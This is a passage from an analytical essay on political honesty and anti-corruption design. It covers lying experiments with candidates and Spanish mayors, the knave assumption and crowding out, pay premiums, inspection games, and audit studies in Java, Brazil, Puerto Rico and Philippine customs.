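Woon and Kanthak then asked a further 100 participants what they thought their opponents had said in the elections without a bonus, and paid them to encourage careful answers. Sixty-two per cent put the chance that their opponent had told the truth below 50%. Participants whose estimate of the chance that their opponent had added six was ten percentage points higher were about 12 points more likely to have added six themselves. Scores on a questionnaire about "Machiavellian" traits, such as a desire for status and a willingness to manipulate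 people, did not predict who lied.

Woon and Kanthak concluded that the exaggeration came mainly from distrust of other candidates. The evidence is suggestive, but participants stated their beliefs after choosing their own messages, and people often assume that others behave as they do, so someone who lied for a different reason might still expect the opponent to have lied. A better test would change what participants expect and see whether their honesty changes. The experiment also left out any risk of exposure, which might deter some candidates from lying in a real campaign.

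If the explanation is right, some candidates who lie would be honest against honest rivals. A rule that convinced candidates their opponents would tell the truth could then reduce lying more than its penalties alone would. It would do less to deter those who lie for the prize, and a seat in parliament is a far bigger prize than the laboratory bonus.

### The Spanish mayors

Janezic and Gallego tested actual politicians, rather than laboratory candidates, with a game in a survey that 816 Spanish mayors answered. The mayors first said how interested they were in a detailed report of the survey's results. At the end, they had to flip a coin and say how it landed. Those who said heads would get the report, and nobody else could see the coin.

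It is impossible to tell from one mayor's answer whether that mayor lied, but the combined answers give an estimate of how many did. About half the coins should have landed heads, but 68% of the mayors reported heads, according to the Portuguese news site Paivense. So of every 100 mayors, about 50 saw tails and only 32 reported it. The other 18 lied, which is 36% of those who had a reason to. With roughly 800 mayors, chance variation in the coin flips could shift this estimate by about six percentage points either way. The calculation assumes that nobody who saw heads reported tails.

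It is hard to tell whether 36% is a lot. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which uses data from 90 experiments, shows that people generally lie surprisingly little, even when they would gain from it, but most of the participants were not mayors deciding whether to lie to get a survey report. Janezic and Gallego found no difference in lying between male and female mayors, but members of Spain's two major parties lied significantly more than other mayors.

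They also found that mayors who reported heads were about eight percentage points more likely to win re-election. Many of these mayors were honest and had seen heads, so the gap understates the difference between honest and dishonest mayors. If 36% of mayors are willing to lie, then 68 in every 100 would report heads, of whom 36 are willing liars (half of whom did see heads) and 32 are honest. All those who reported tails were honest. The eight-point gap between mayors who reported heads and those who reported tails then implies a gap of about 15 points between willing liars and honest mayors.

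Janezic and Gallego suggested that dishonesty might help politicians survive in office. It might, but the correlation between mayors' lying and their reelection does not show that lying wins votes. The mayors lied to researchers about a coin flip, and voters never saw them do it. The lie shows at most a general willingness to lie, and mayors who have it may differ from others in ambition, party or energy. Mayors planning another term also had more reason to lie, because lying could get them a report on what other mayors think, which is more useful to someone who plans to stay in office.

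The study also counts mayors who retire as not re-elected, so the result could arise if honest mayors were just more likely to step down. Among the 627 mayors who ran again, the gap shrinks to about six points, with a standard error of about four, so chance could easily produce it. The study is good evidence that many politicians will lie for a small private benefit, but it doesn't reliably show how much lying helps them at the polls.

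### When voters find out

How much support a candidate loses when he is caught lying depends largely on which party's supporters are judging him. In five American studies summarised by Carnegie Mellon University, participants read about a Democratic or Republican politician whose public statements a fact-checker had labelled false. People often excused their own party's politicians by dismissing the report as fake news or assuming the politician didn't know he was wrong. Even when the researchers accounted for these excuses, both Republicans and Democrats judged their own party's falsehoods more acceptable than the other party's.

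This tolerance was strongest for false statements that advanced the party's declared policies, and weaker for lies about a politician's own past or lies meant to stop eligible people from voting. So a candidate's own supporters may be less forgiving if he invents a military record than if he invents a statistic about immigration.

In surveys that Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2024, many respondents knowingly supported factually inaccurate statements by politicians they favoured, and justified them in moral terms. Both Democrats and Republicans asked for objective evidence when they judged the other side, but accepted some broader "truth" when they judged their own. These results suggest that better information would not be enough to stop partisans from tolerating falsehoods.

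Suppose that two candidates are tied, with 40% of voters committed to each and the remaining 20% split evenly between them. One candidate is then caught lying. If a fifth of all his supporters switched sides, he would lose ten percentage points, and the election by 60 to 40. If only a fifth of his uncommitted supporters switched, he would lose two points, and the election by 52 to 48. If the lie had already won him more than two points, he would still have gained more votes from it than he lost. His supporters may punish him more in a party primary, because they can reject him there without helping the other party.

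Exposing a politician's lies still has some effect. In an experiment published in February 2026, people were less tolerant of a fictitious politician's violations of democratic norms when the researchers presented him as untruthful. The experiment measured tolerance of other misconduct, and the Carnegie Mellon studies asked what people found acceptable. Neither measured votes, so they don't show how many percentage points a candidate loses by lying.

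Voters also punish some false statements without treating them as lies. The political economists Neil Malhotra and Yotam Margalit, whose work Chipman describes, found that people turn against politicians whose optimistic predictions fail, even when the politician had no control over the outcome, because a bad forecast suggests incompetence. Voters therefore punish honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception, and only after the outcome is known. Ken Shotts and his colleagues modelled a related problem, in which a leader must choose between a popular policy and one she knows is better. Her temptation to pander grows as the election approaches, because voters have less time to see the results. Voters likewise have little time to discover that a promise made in the last week of a campaign is false.

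### What telling the truth costs

The advantage of a lie is the number of votes it wins beyond what the best honest message would have won. An honest message may do better than politicians fear. David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with eight American state legislators who wrote to their constituents about issues such as the minimum wage and marijuana. As Chipman reports, voters who learned that their legislator disagreed with them did not approve of the legislator any less, and some adopted the legislator's view. It made no difference whether the letter gave reasons. If this is typical, a politician gains little by hiding an unpopular opinion. However, these were sitting legislators who had agreed to take part, and no opponent was attacking them for what they wrote.

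Politicians can also mislead people without stating anything false. In 2007, while the Senate was debating immigration reform, Malhotra and two colleagues arranged for constituents to send each US senator one letter in favour of the reform and another against it. The senators who replied were open about how they had voted but chose different details for each side. A supporter of immigration might hear about an amendment to give more green cards to the parents of citizens, and an opponent about extra money for border security. These tailored replies raised support among constituents who disagreed with the senator, and some of them believed afterwards that the senator held the opposite position to the one stated in the reply. A candidate who refuses to say anything false but is willing to write such replies gives up much less than one who refuses to deceive at all.

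## Deciding what motives to design for

Whoever writes the rules usually can't tell in advance which politicians would refuse any bribe and which would take whatever they could get away with, so the same rules have to cover both. Hume advised assuming that everyone is a knave. Critics object that rules written for knaves offend honest people and can make them behave worse. How strict the rules should be depends mostly on how much harm a knave does under a lenient rule and how many knaves a strict rule creates.

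### The case for assuming the worst

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) compared a constitution to a building contract. A customer who has to pay in advance asks about a builder's reputation and avoids anyone who seems likely to cheat. But her lawyer drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue. Neither of them has to believe he is one, because the contract is there to protect her in case he is.

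Their main argument is that harm grows faster than the price increase that causes it. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the price that maximises profit, while the other half are public-spirited and charge the competitive price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the loss to society grows with the square of the price increase, so a monopolist who charged the average price, halfway between the two, would do a quarter of the full damage. The actual monopolists do half of the full damage on average, since half of them do all of it and the rest do none. An economist who judged monopoly by the average monopolist would therefore underestimate the damage by half. To get the right figure from a single imaginary monopolist, she would have to assume he was greedier than average and charged a price 71% of the way from the competitive price to the profit-maximising one.

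The same reasoning applies to public office. Suppose that a trusting rule, which leaves officials free to use their judgement, yields a public benefit of 10 with an honest official and −200 with a knave. A strict rule yields 6 with an honest official, who now has to spend time on paperwork, and −10 with a knave. If s is the share of knaves, the average results are

trusting rule: 10 − 210s

strict rule: 6 − 16s

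The strict rule is better once s exceeds 4/194, or about 2%. If 5% of officials are knaves, the trusting rule yields −0.5 and the strict rule yields 5.2, even though the other 95% would do more good under the trusting rule.

This calculation gives rare disasters their full weight without assuming that everyone is a knave. A designer who assumed that could choose badly. For example, a third rule might be so restrictive that an honest official achieves nothing under it, while a knave does only 5 units of harm. It is the best of the three rules if everyone is a knave, but with 5% knaves it yields −0.25, far below the 5.2 from the ordinary strict rule.

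The alternative Kornhauser described is to consider how a rule would work with each kind of person and weight the results by how likely each kind is. He also pointed out that self-interest isn't the worst possible motive, because a malicious official could do more damage than a greedy one. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule likewise wants constitution-makers to consider all the relevant risks together. Brennan later gave up the position he had defended with Buchanan.

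### How a few knaves can change everyone's behaviour

Brennan and Buchanan also argued that selfish behaviour drives out good behaviour, much as bad money drives out good. In an example based on theirs, two politicians each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets $30, and if both cheat, each gets $20. A politician who cheats alone gets $31 and leaves the other with nothing. Each is mildly altruistic and values a dollar for the other at ten cents.

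Such a politician would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates, because she gets 33 (30 + 3) by cooperating and 31 by cheating. Against a cheat, she gets 22 by cheating and only 3.1 by cooperating. She therefore cooperates only if she is at least 90% sure that the other politician will. If 15% of politicians always cheated and nobody could tell which ones, the other 85% would cheat too.

Kornhauser replied that selfishness doesn't always win, since cooperative behaviour survives in some models and even drives selfishness out in others. The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual cheating paid $5 instead of $20, the altruist would need to be only 55% sure that the other politician would cooperate. Where the argument does apply, it gives a good reason for penalties that has little to do with punishing knaves. In the original example, a $5 penalty for cheating lowers the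 confidence the altruist needs from 90% to 67%, so cooperating would be worthwhile for the altruistic 85% if they expected each other to do the same.

### When controls make people behave worse

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey made the main objection to the knave assumption in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (1997, reissued in 2002). *Crowding out* happens when rewards, penalties or distrustful controls weaken a person's own motive to behave well. Frey accepted that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but thought it should also treat citizens and politicians as basically trustworthy. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes two ways crowding out can happen. People who feel controlled may stop relying on their own motives because outside pressure already makes them behave well. Others feel that nobody appreciates their good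 intentions, and so lose some of them. Controls that people regard as supportive can instead strengthen their own motives, especially if those people had a say in the decision.

The economist Samuel Bowles gives an example from Haifa, where six day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents then came late about twice as often, and kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. They seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. In a book manuscript, Bowles also discusses incentives as "bad news", meaning that people may infer from a penalty that whoever imposed it distrusts them.

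Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the effect of distrust. An agent received 120 points and could give some to a principal, who got two points for each one given. The principal could require a minimum transfer or leave the amount up to the agent. When the principal could require ten points, agents gave 17.5 on average if the principal did so and 23.0 if not. The requirement forced selfish agents to give something, but more generous agents cut back by a larger total. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

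*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the low and medium versions of the experiment three times, with a total of 364 participants. The results largely conflicted with the original findings, and most of the hidden costs were small. In a further version, 228 people received the same fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. So people may be less sensitive to distrust when money is at stake than in hypothetical choices. Frey and Jegen, in a survey written before either experiment, had called the evidence for crowding out compelling, but the effect now looks more dependent on the setting.

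Bribery experiments are closer to the designer's problem than experiments on transfers between strangers. In *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation*, Schulze and Frank (2003) let participants take bribes at a third party's expense, either with no chance of detection or with some risk of being caught and losing money. They reasoned that monitoring could both deter bribe-taking and crowd out honest motives, and that the two effects should show up among different people. Those who would take the largest bribe have no honest motive to lose, so if fewer people take it under monitoring, deterrence must be the reason. If fewer people refuse all bribes, crowding out must have outweighed deterrence among the honest. They found that monitoring deterred corruption but also destroyed some of the motive for honesty.

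A designer could easily misread such a result. Suppose that, without monitoring, 20 of 100 officials take no bribes, 60 take $1,000 each and 20 take $10,000 each. With monitoring, five take nothing, 90 take $1,000 and five take $10,000. Total bribes fall from $260,000 to $140,000, but the number of officials who take nothing falls by three quarters. Monitoring works if the aim is to save money, but a business that refuses to pay bribes now has fewer officials who will deal with it.

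*If you want to contain corruption promote intrinsic motivation* (2023) describes an experiment in which an auditor judged participants' guesses and awarded a prize. A good guess raised the chance of winning by about 40 percentage points, and a bribe by about ten. The article concludes that honest judgement mattered more than bribery by an order of magnitude, but the ratio is about four to one. Auditors evidently wanted to judge honestly, and that motive is worth protecting. Still, the ten points gained by bribing are a serious handicap for a competitor who won't pay.

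Medium enforcement may be the worst kind. Bohnet, Frey and Huck found, in a model and a laboratory test, that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. When enforcement is weak, people deal only with partners they have reason to trust, so people benefit from a reputation for honesty. When it is medium, they feel safe enough to deal with anyone, but the penalty is still too small to deter cheating.

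The evidence from actual governments is indirect. Frey and colleagues compared tax evasion in Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978, adjusting for audits, fines and tax rates. Taxpayers in the cantons with the most direct democracy concealed a share of their income 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, while the share in cantons that relied most on elected representatives was four points above it. Cantons that hold many referendums may differ in other ways that encourage honesty. Also, a referendum lets voters overrule politicians, so these results are better evidence for trusting citizens than for trusting officials.

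### How much crowding out a strict rule can survive

In the example of the two rules, 5% of officials were knaves to begin with, and the trusting rule yielded −0.5. The strict rule yields 6 − 16s, where s is the share of knaves. This falls to −0.5 only when s reaches about 41%, so the strict rule remains better unless it turns more than a third of all officials into knaves. If the share stayed at 5%, the strict rule would lose its advantage only if it demoralised honest officials so much that they achieved nothing. No experiment described above suggests effects that large in public office.

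The strict rule can raise the share of knaves this much and still be better only because a knave under the trusting rule does 200 units of harm. If the harm were 20 units, the strict rule would be better only when more than 29% of officials were knaves. Even if 35% were knaves already, the strict rule would lose its advantage once it raised their share to 41%. Crowding out is therefore a minor objection to strict control of a treasury or an election count, but a serious one for an office where a bad official can do only a little more harm than a good one does good.

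Some defenders of strict constitutions go further and say Frey has the effect backwards. They argue that politics creates knaves under any constitution, and that strict rules cultivate virtue better than lenient ones.

Politics plausibly makes people worse, because politicians who want to keep their jobs have to please party leaders and voters. This doesn't answer Frey, since one constitution may still create more knaves than another, but it does help the case for strict rules. Suppose that 20% of politicians become knaves under the trusting rule and 30% under the strict one. With the original figures, the strict rule does much better despite creating more knaves, yielding 1.2 compared with −32 for the trusting rule. To show that politics changes people, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they enter it. The Spanish mayors who lied about a coin flip may have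 been just as dishonest before they ran for office. Brennan and Buchanan expected power to go to those who most want to use it, which would fill politics with knaves even if politics changed no one.

The claim that strict rules make people virtuous relies on habit. Aristotle, whom Bowles (2005) quotes, thought that lawgivers make citizens good by forming good habits in them. If strict rules do this, people should keep behaving well after the controls end. The Haifa parents didn't, but the fine had never made them punctual. In Schulze and Frank's experiment, monitoring weakened honesty, but a laboratory session is too short to form a habit. The short-run evidence is against the claim, and nobody has tested it properly over a whole career. A more modest claim is easier to defend: strict rules can let honest people stay honest by protecting them from cheats, as the $5 penalty did, without improving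 anyone's character.

### Screening before punishment

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a compromise in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996). He assumes that most people are willing to comply but can be corrupted. Coates noted in a review that Pettit counts a desire for social acceptance as part of self-interest, so an official may care about a colleague's respect as well as a fine.

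Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, sets out Pettit's strategy in three steps, the first of which is to screen people and options. Lawyers can reject a juror who has an interest in the case, for example, without accusing the juror of planning to cheat. A rule that stops ministers from awarding contracts to their own donors would work the same way. It removes the temptation, so the designer doesn't need a penalty large enough to outweigh it. Screening can also add options, such as a channel for complaints or a right for parliament to call experts.

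The next step is to choose sanctions that don't treat everyone as a suspect. Pettit worries that heavy sanctions make people think about offending when they otherwise wouldn't. Most library users never consider stealing a book, but a prominent penalty might prompt them to work out the odds of getting caught. A worker who has to watch the clock under threat of punishment also learns where the supervision is weak. A new penalty can lead people who have always complied to think that others don't. Regulated firms sometimes respond to a punitive regulator by sharing loopholes and lobbying against the rules.

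Heavy penalties come last, for people who keep offending. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite designed a scheme like this for business regulation and called it an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to a harsher measure only after milder ones fail, with the loss of a firm's licence as a last resort. The threat of the harshest penalties is supposed to make persuasion work.

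Politics is harder to regulate than business. A factory that pollutes in March will still be there in April, but a candidate who cheats in the last week of a campaign may have won before the regulator sends a warning. If he then appoints the next regulator, that regulator may never take the later steps.

### When to be strict and when to escalate

The earlier figures can show when escalation is worth the risk. Suppose an official serves for ten years, and a knave does as much damage as the rule allows every year. Escalation keeps an official under the trusting rule until inspectors detect an offence, then applies the strict rule from the following year.

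| Rule | Honest official, ten years | Knave, ten years | Average if 5% are knaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting throughout | 100 | −2,000 | −5 |
| Strict throughout | 60 | −100 | 52 |
| Escalation, every offence detected | 100 | −290 | 80.5 |
| Escalation, one offence in four detected | 100 | −817 | 54.1 |

Escalation is better than strictness until knaves exceed about 17% of officials if inspectors catch every offence, or about 5% if they catch only one in four. Escalation therefore suits cases where offences are easy to detect, one offence does limited damage and the official will be there long enough to respond. Expense claims and late declarations of gifts are good candidates.

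Strict rules for everyone are better where a single offence could be disastrous or irreversible, as in counting votes or controlling the police. They are also better where inspectors rarely detect offences. Strictness may cause less resentment if the people who impose it are also bound by it. In one experiment on informal agreements, a required minimum reduced effort when it bound only one party, but not when it bound both. Someone also has to enforce strict rules. Farrant and Paganelli object that Buchanan's theory implicitly relies on angels to write and enforce the rules that restrain the knaves. If a governing party can choose its own auditors, a knave in that party may do far more than 10 units of harm.

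Designers should expect some damage to honest motives and look for it. A rise in recorded offences is weak evidence of damage, since more inspections find more offences even if conduct hasn't changed. It is more worrying if fewer officials refuse all bribes while the largest bribes become rarer, as in Schulze and Frank's experiment. Officials may also stop doing more than the rules require. Schulze and Frank mention Swiss professors who taught more than the required eight hours a week until the authorities began monitoring them, and then cut back to the minimum. Conduct may also get worse in tasks that nobody inspects, because crowding out can spread from one area to another, as Frey and colleagues warn.

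Resignations are harder to interpret because a good control should drive out some people, so the designer needs to look at who leaves. If officials with clean audit records resign more often after the control begins, and those with poor records stay, the control is probably selecting for the wrong people. To check whether the control is the cause, the designer can introduce it in some offices chosen by lottery and compare resignations there with those elsewhere. If clean officials leave only where the control applies, the designer should first try changing how inspectors treat them rather than reducing the penalty, which would also make vice more rewarding.

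## Setting penalties and inspections

Whoever writes a strict rule must decide how heavily to punish offenders and how often to look for them. These decisions depend on each other because officials watch what inspectors do, and inspectors may adjust to what officials do.

### Making a job too good to lose

An official who loses her job for taking a bribe also loses whatever it paid above the best alternative open to her. The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out how large this loss has to be to keep her honest. Suppose a bribe is worth b, the chance that taking it costs the official her job is p, and the job is worth W more to her than the alternative. If she takes the bribe, she gains b and can expect to lose pW. She refuses it when

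pW ≥ b, or W ≥ b/p

If the bribe is 1,000 and one bribe-taker in ten loses the job, the pay premium has to be 10,000. If only one in twenty loses the job, the premium has to be 20,000.

The chance of dismissal is usually much lower than the chance of inspection. Suppose inspectors visit one official in ten and find proof against half of the guilty officials they visit, and superiors dismiss half of those. Then p is only 2.5%, and the premium has to be 40,000. Better evidence or firmer superiors would reduce the required premium as effectively as more inspections.

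The government doesn't have to pay the whole premium every year, because a pension worth 10,000, which officials forfeit if they lose their jobs, puts the same 10,000 at risk each year until they retire. The pension has to be somewhat larger for young officials, who care less about money they will get in 30 years. The premium is still expensive, but in Becker and Stigler's analysis the government can recover the cost by charging officials a fee when they take the job. The fee works like a deposit, which honest officials get back through their pay and corrupt ones risk losing. For an elected post, the fee would also keep out candidates without savings.

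A premium also makes an elected seat more valuable, which makes vice in the campaign harder to deter. In the contest model, if vice doubles the effect of campaign spending, every extra 10,000 in the value of the seat adds about 1,900 to the cost needed to deter a candidate from using vice against an honest rival. A city that pays its mayor a premium to discourage bribe-taking could therefore make candidates more willing to lie to win the office.

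### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce vice

Becker and Stigler's condition treats the chance of punishment as fixed. But inspectors have other things to do and may inspect less if they rarely find anything. In the *inspection game*, an official who engages in vice gains g if no inspector comes and loses F if one does. An inspection costs the inspector c and is worth B to her if it uncovers vice. Let g = 10, F = 90, c = 2 and B = 20.

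If the official were always honest, the inspector would save 2 by staying away. If she always stayed away, he would use vice and gain 10. But if he always used vice, she would always inspect, since she would spend 2 to gain 20, and he would go back to being honest. The only equilibrium is for both to be unpredictable. If she inspects with probability q, vice brings him (1 − q)g − qF on average. He is willing to vary his conduct only if this equals the zero he gets from honesty, so

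q = g / (g + F) = 10/100 = 10%

If he uses vice with probability v, an inspection brings her vB − c on average. She is willing to vary her conduct only if this is also zero, so

v = c / B = 2/20 = 10%

The penalty F does not appear in the formula for the vice rate. If the government raises the penalty from 90 to 190, the inspection rate falls to 5%, and officials use vice as often as before.

The heavier penalty may work for a while. At the old inspection rate, the official would now lose 10 on average from vice, so he stops. The inspector then finds nothing and turns to other work, and vice gradually becomes worthwhile again. Evaluators could therefore see a success in the first year that later disappears.

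| Change | Inspection rate | Vice rate | Offenders caught per 1,000 officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Cost of an inspection falls from 2 to 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Value of finding vice rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 5% | 5 |

In this game, the way to reduce vice is to change the inspector's incentives, by making inspections cheaper or rewarding her more for finding something. But all three reforms halve the number of offenders caught, so someone who saw only that number could not tell the useless reform from the two useful ones.

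Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, pointed out that when a game has no equilibrium in which the players act predictably, a change in one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour. Treating a rational opponent like the weather is a mistake he called the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". A person deciding whether to stay at home can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who also make choices.

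### Committing to inspect

The penalty matters again if the inspector cannot cut back on inspections. Suppose a law makes her inspect 101 of every 1,000 officials, drawn at random, whatever she found last year. With F = 90, honesty now leaves an official slightly better off than vice, so all 1,000 stay honest. Without the law, she would make 100 inspections, and 100 officials would use vice. The extra inspection makes so much difference because the officials were already indifferent between vice and honesty, and they know she won't inspect less once they behave.

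If the government raises the penalty to 190, it needs only 51 inspections, which halves the cost of keeping officials honest. It could instead keep making 101 inspections and deter people with more to gain. At that rate, raising the penalty from 90 to 190 increases the gain from vice below which people are deterred from about 10 to about 21. Since real officials differ in what they could gain, vice would fall gradually as the penalty rises.

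Such a promise is hard to keep because the better it works, the more it looks like a waste of money. An inspector who has found nothing for two years will struggle to defend her budget. Setting the number of audits by law, or holding the draw in public, makes it harder for her, or for a government that would prefer to do without her, to reduce the number quietly.

### Certain audits in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a promise of this kind in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road as part of a project costing about $8,900 on average. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken chose 283 of the villages at random by subdistrict. Officials there learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

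Village officials had to report how they spent the money. To check the reports, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and asked workers about their wages. In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. The estimated reduction for the road itself ranges from 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and chance could explain the lowest estimate. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was about nine points by every method.

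Missing spending seems to have fallen because of the threat of an audit. It fell about as much in villages where auditors came only after construction, when the engineers had already taken their measurements, as in villages where auditors also came during construction.

About a fifth of the money still disappeared, even though the officials were certain to face an audit. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faults that don't prove theft, such as an irregular expenditure ledger (50% of villages) or an improper tender (38%). Prosecutors rarely charged village officials, so p in Becker and Stigler's formula was still low despite the 100% inspection rate. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. So an audit may deter more theft when somebody will soon have an opportunity to punish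 the thief.

Olken also tried to get the villagers to do the monitoring. He had 300 or 500 invitations handed out to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. This raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, but hardly changed the total amount missing. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not fall. Labourers who go to a meeting may recover their own pay, but if they expose a shortage of gravel, the benefit goes to everyone who uses the road. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them, which kept the village government from steering them to its supporters.

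Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined this experiment and found that the measures to involve villagers had a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they think the government is doing it. Adding citizen monitoring to a good audit may therefore cost more money without any added benefit.

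### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each one checking how it used federal money. The audit office then publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors and the police. The chance of selection in any one lottery has averaged 1.3%.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that the same lottery had picked for the first time. Both groups had faced the same risk of selection, so the difference between them shows the effect of having experienced an audit. The previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer corrupt irregularities. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by about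 20%, from 2.6% to about 3.1%.

Mismanagement, such as missing paperwork, did not clearly fall. Avis and colleagues estimated that reduced corruption saved R$355,000 a year in the average municipality, which received R$15 million in federal transfers. They assumed that the money stolen fell in proportion to the number of irregularities. A mayor who replaced several small frauds with one big one would have reduced that number without stealing any less.

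Audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring towns, but apparently only when mayors heard about them. In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional neighbouring municipality that had been audited reduced corruption by a further 7.5%, while towns without local media showed no such effect.

The audit office has also tested the effect of a warning. In May 2009 it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Avis and colleagues report Zamboni and Litschig's finding that the share of purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Olken raised the risk of an audit by 96 points and reduced missing spending by about 30%. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but they suggest that the first few audits may deter much more than the last few, as in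 the city with five audit teams.

In the 2016 working paper version of their study, Avis and colleagues attributed 94% of the fall in corruption to the fear of consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution or a damaged reputation. A mayor convicted of misconduct cannot run for any office for at least five years. Their model also suggested that a pay premium would do little to reduce corruption. In their simulations, raising the value of holding office by as much as the average mayor steals reduced corruption among first-term mayors by only 3%. Raising the legal and other non-electoral costs of corruption by 5% reduced it by about 20%.

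The premium has so little effect because voters in the sample hardly reacted to the corruption that auditors found, which meant that stealing barely increased a mayor's risk of losing the job. If p is close to zero, b/p is very large. But the simulation uses only 319 audits, and such a large effect from a 5% change in costs is surprising.

The audit programme is less of a threat than it was at its height. It started with 26 municipalities and soon grew to 60 every two to four months, but audits became much less frequent after the 2008 elections. By February 2015 the government had held 40 lotteries and audited 1,949 municipalities.

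### When the findings reach voters

Ferraz and Finan (2008) compared Brazilian municipalities audited before the 2004 municipal elections with those audited afterwards, taking into account how much corruption the auditors found. As Avis and colleagues recount, voters who had the findings in time punished corrupt mayors and rewarded honest ones. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that voters did the same in 2008. By then the audit office had stopped issuing summaries, which had served as press releases, and was posting only the full reports. This may partly explain the difference, since few voters will read a full audit report.

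Telling voters directly has not worked well either. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) report on coordinated randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. They completed six of the seven trials they planned, with 24,007 observations in all. Within two months of an election, voters received a leaflet, text message or video about the incumbent's performance, which in some trials included auditors' findings. Support for the incumbent rose by 0.62 percentage points among voters who received better news than they expected and by 0.36 points among those who received worse, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

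These trials were likely to detect only effects of about five points or more. The margin of error on the estimated effect of bad news runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5, so an incumbent could still lose a close election because of bad news. Dunning and colleagues also delivered the information to each voter privately, whereas a radio report reaches a whole town at once and gives the opposition something to campaign on. The results are a strong reason not to rely on leaflets as the main penalty for corruption, but they don't show that publishing audits is useless.

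*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) examined audits of municipalities in Puerto Rico. Auditors there visit municipalities in an order fixed in the 1950s, so whether a report comes out before or after an election is largely an accident. Corruption was about two thirds lower in municipalities whose reports came out before an election. But these municipalities were no less corrupt in the next round of audits, although their mayors were more likely to win re-election. Mayors seem to have behaved well while voters were about to see the results, and then exploited the good reputation this gave them. Puerto Rico's mayors have no term limits, so one clean report can help a mayor for years. A designer who wants voters to punish corruption should therefore arrange for a new report before every election.

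In a newer study of the same programme, *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023) estimated that reported corruption in a municipality rose by 10% when two thirds of its neighbours had audits timed before an election. For offences by mayors and vice-mayors who had served more than one term, it rose by 51%. They attribute this to mayors' concern for their reputation among other mayors. An honest mayor earns special respect where most are corrupt, and this respect shrinks as audits make honesty more common nearby.

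The Brazilian results were the opposite, perhaps because the lottery was new and mayors learned something about the risk from each audit in a neighbouring municipality. Puerto Rico has audited its municipalities since 1953, so its mayors had less to learn. The explanation based on respect is plausible but hard to test, since nobody measured what the mayors thought of one another.

### Where vice goes when inspectors arrive

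The auditors in Java checked receipts and road surfaces but did not check whom the officials had hired. Guaranteed audits made relatives of village government members eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work. Officials probably gave jobs to their families to make up for some of the money they could no longer steal. Olken also considered whether officials hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job, but the audits did not bring more work to villagers with many other social ties, who should also have been trustworthy. Paying a relative who does the work costs the village less than losing the same amount to theft, so the change was still an improvement.

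When the Philippines tightened customs inspections, importers switched to another way of avoiding duty. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a programme under which private firms inspected goods from nine countries before shipment. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split or undervalued theirs to stay below the limit. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Importers made less use of small shipments but began sending goods through export processing zones, which charged no duty. Measured against imports from other countries, which needed no inspection, the shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

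In Yang's model, tighter enforcement could increase evasion. Each smuggling method has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, and a variable cost that grows with the square of the share of goods smuggled. In this example, splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a variable cost of 100 times that square, while using a processing zone has a fixed cost of 20 and a variable cost of 62.5 times the square. The government then raises the variable cost of splitting shipments from 100 to 150 times the square.

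| Importer | Method before | Duty avoided before | Method after | Duty avoided after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
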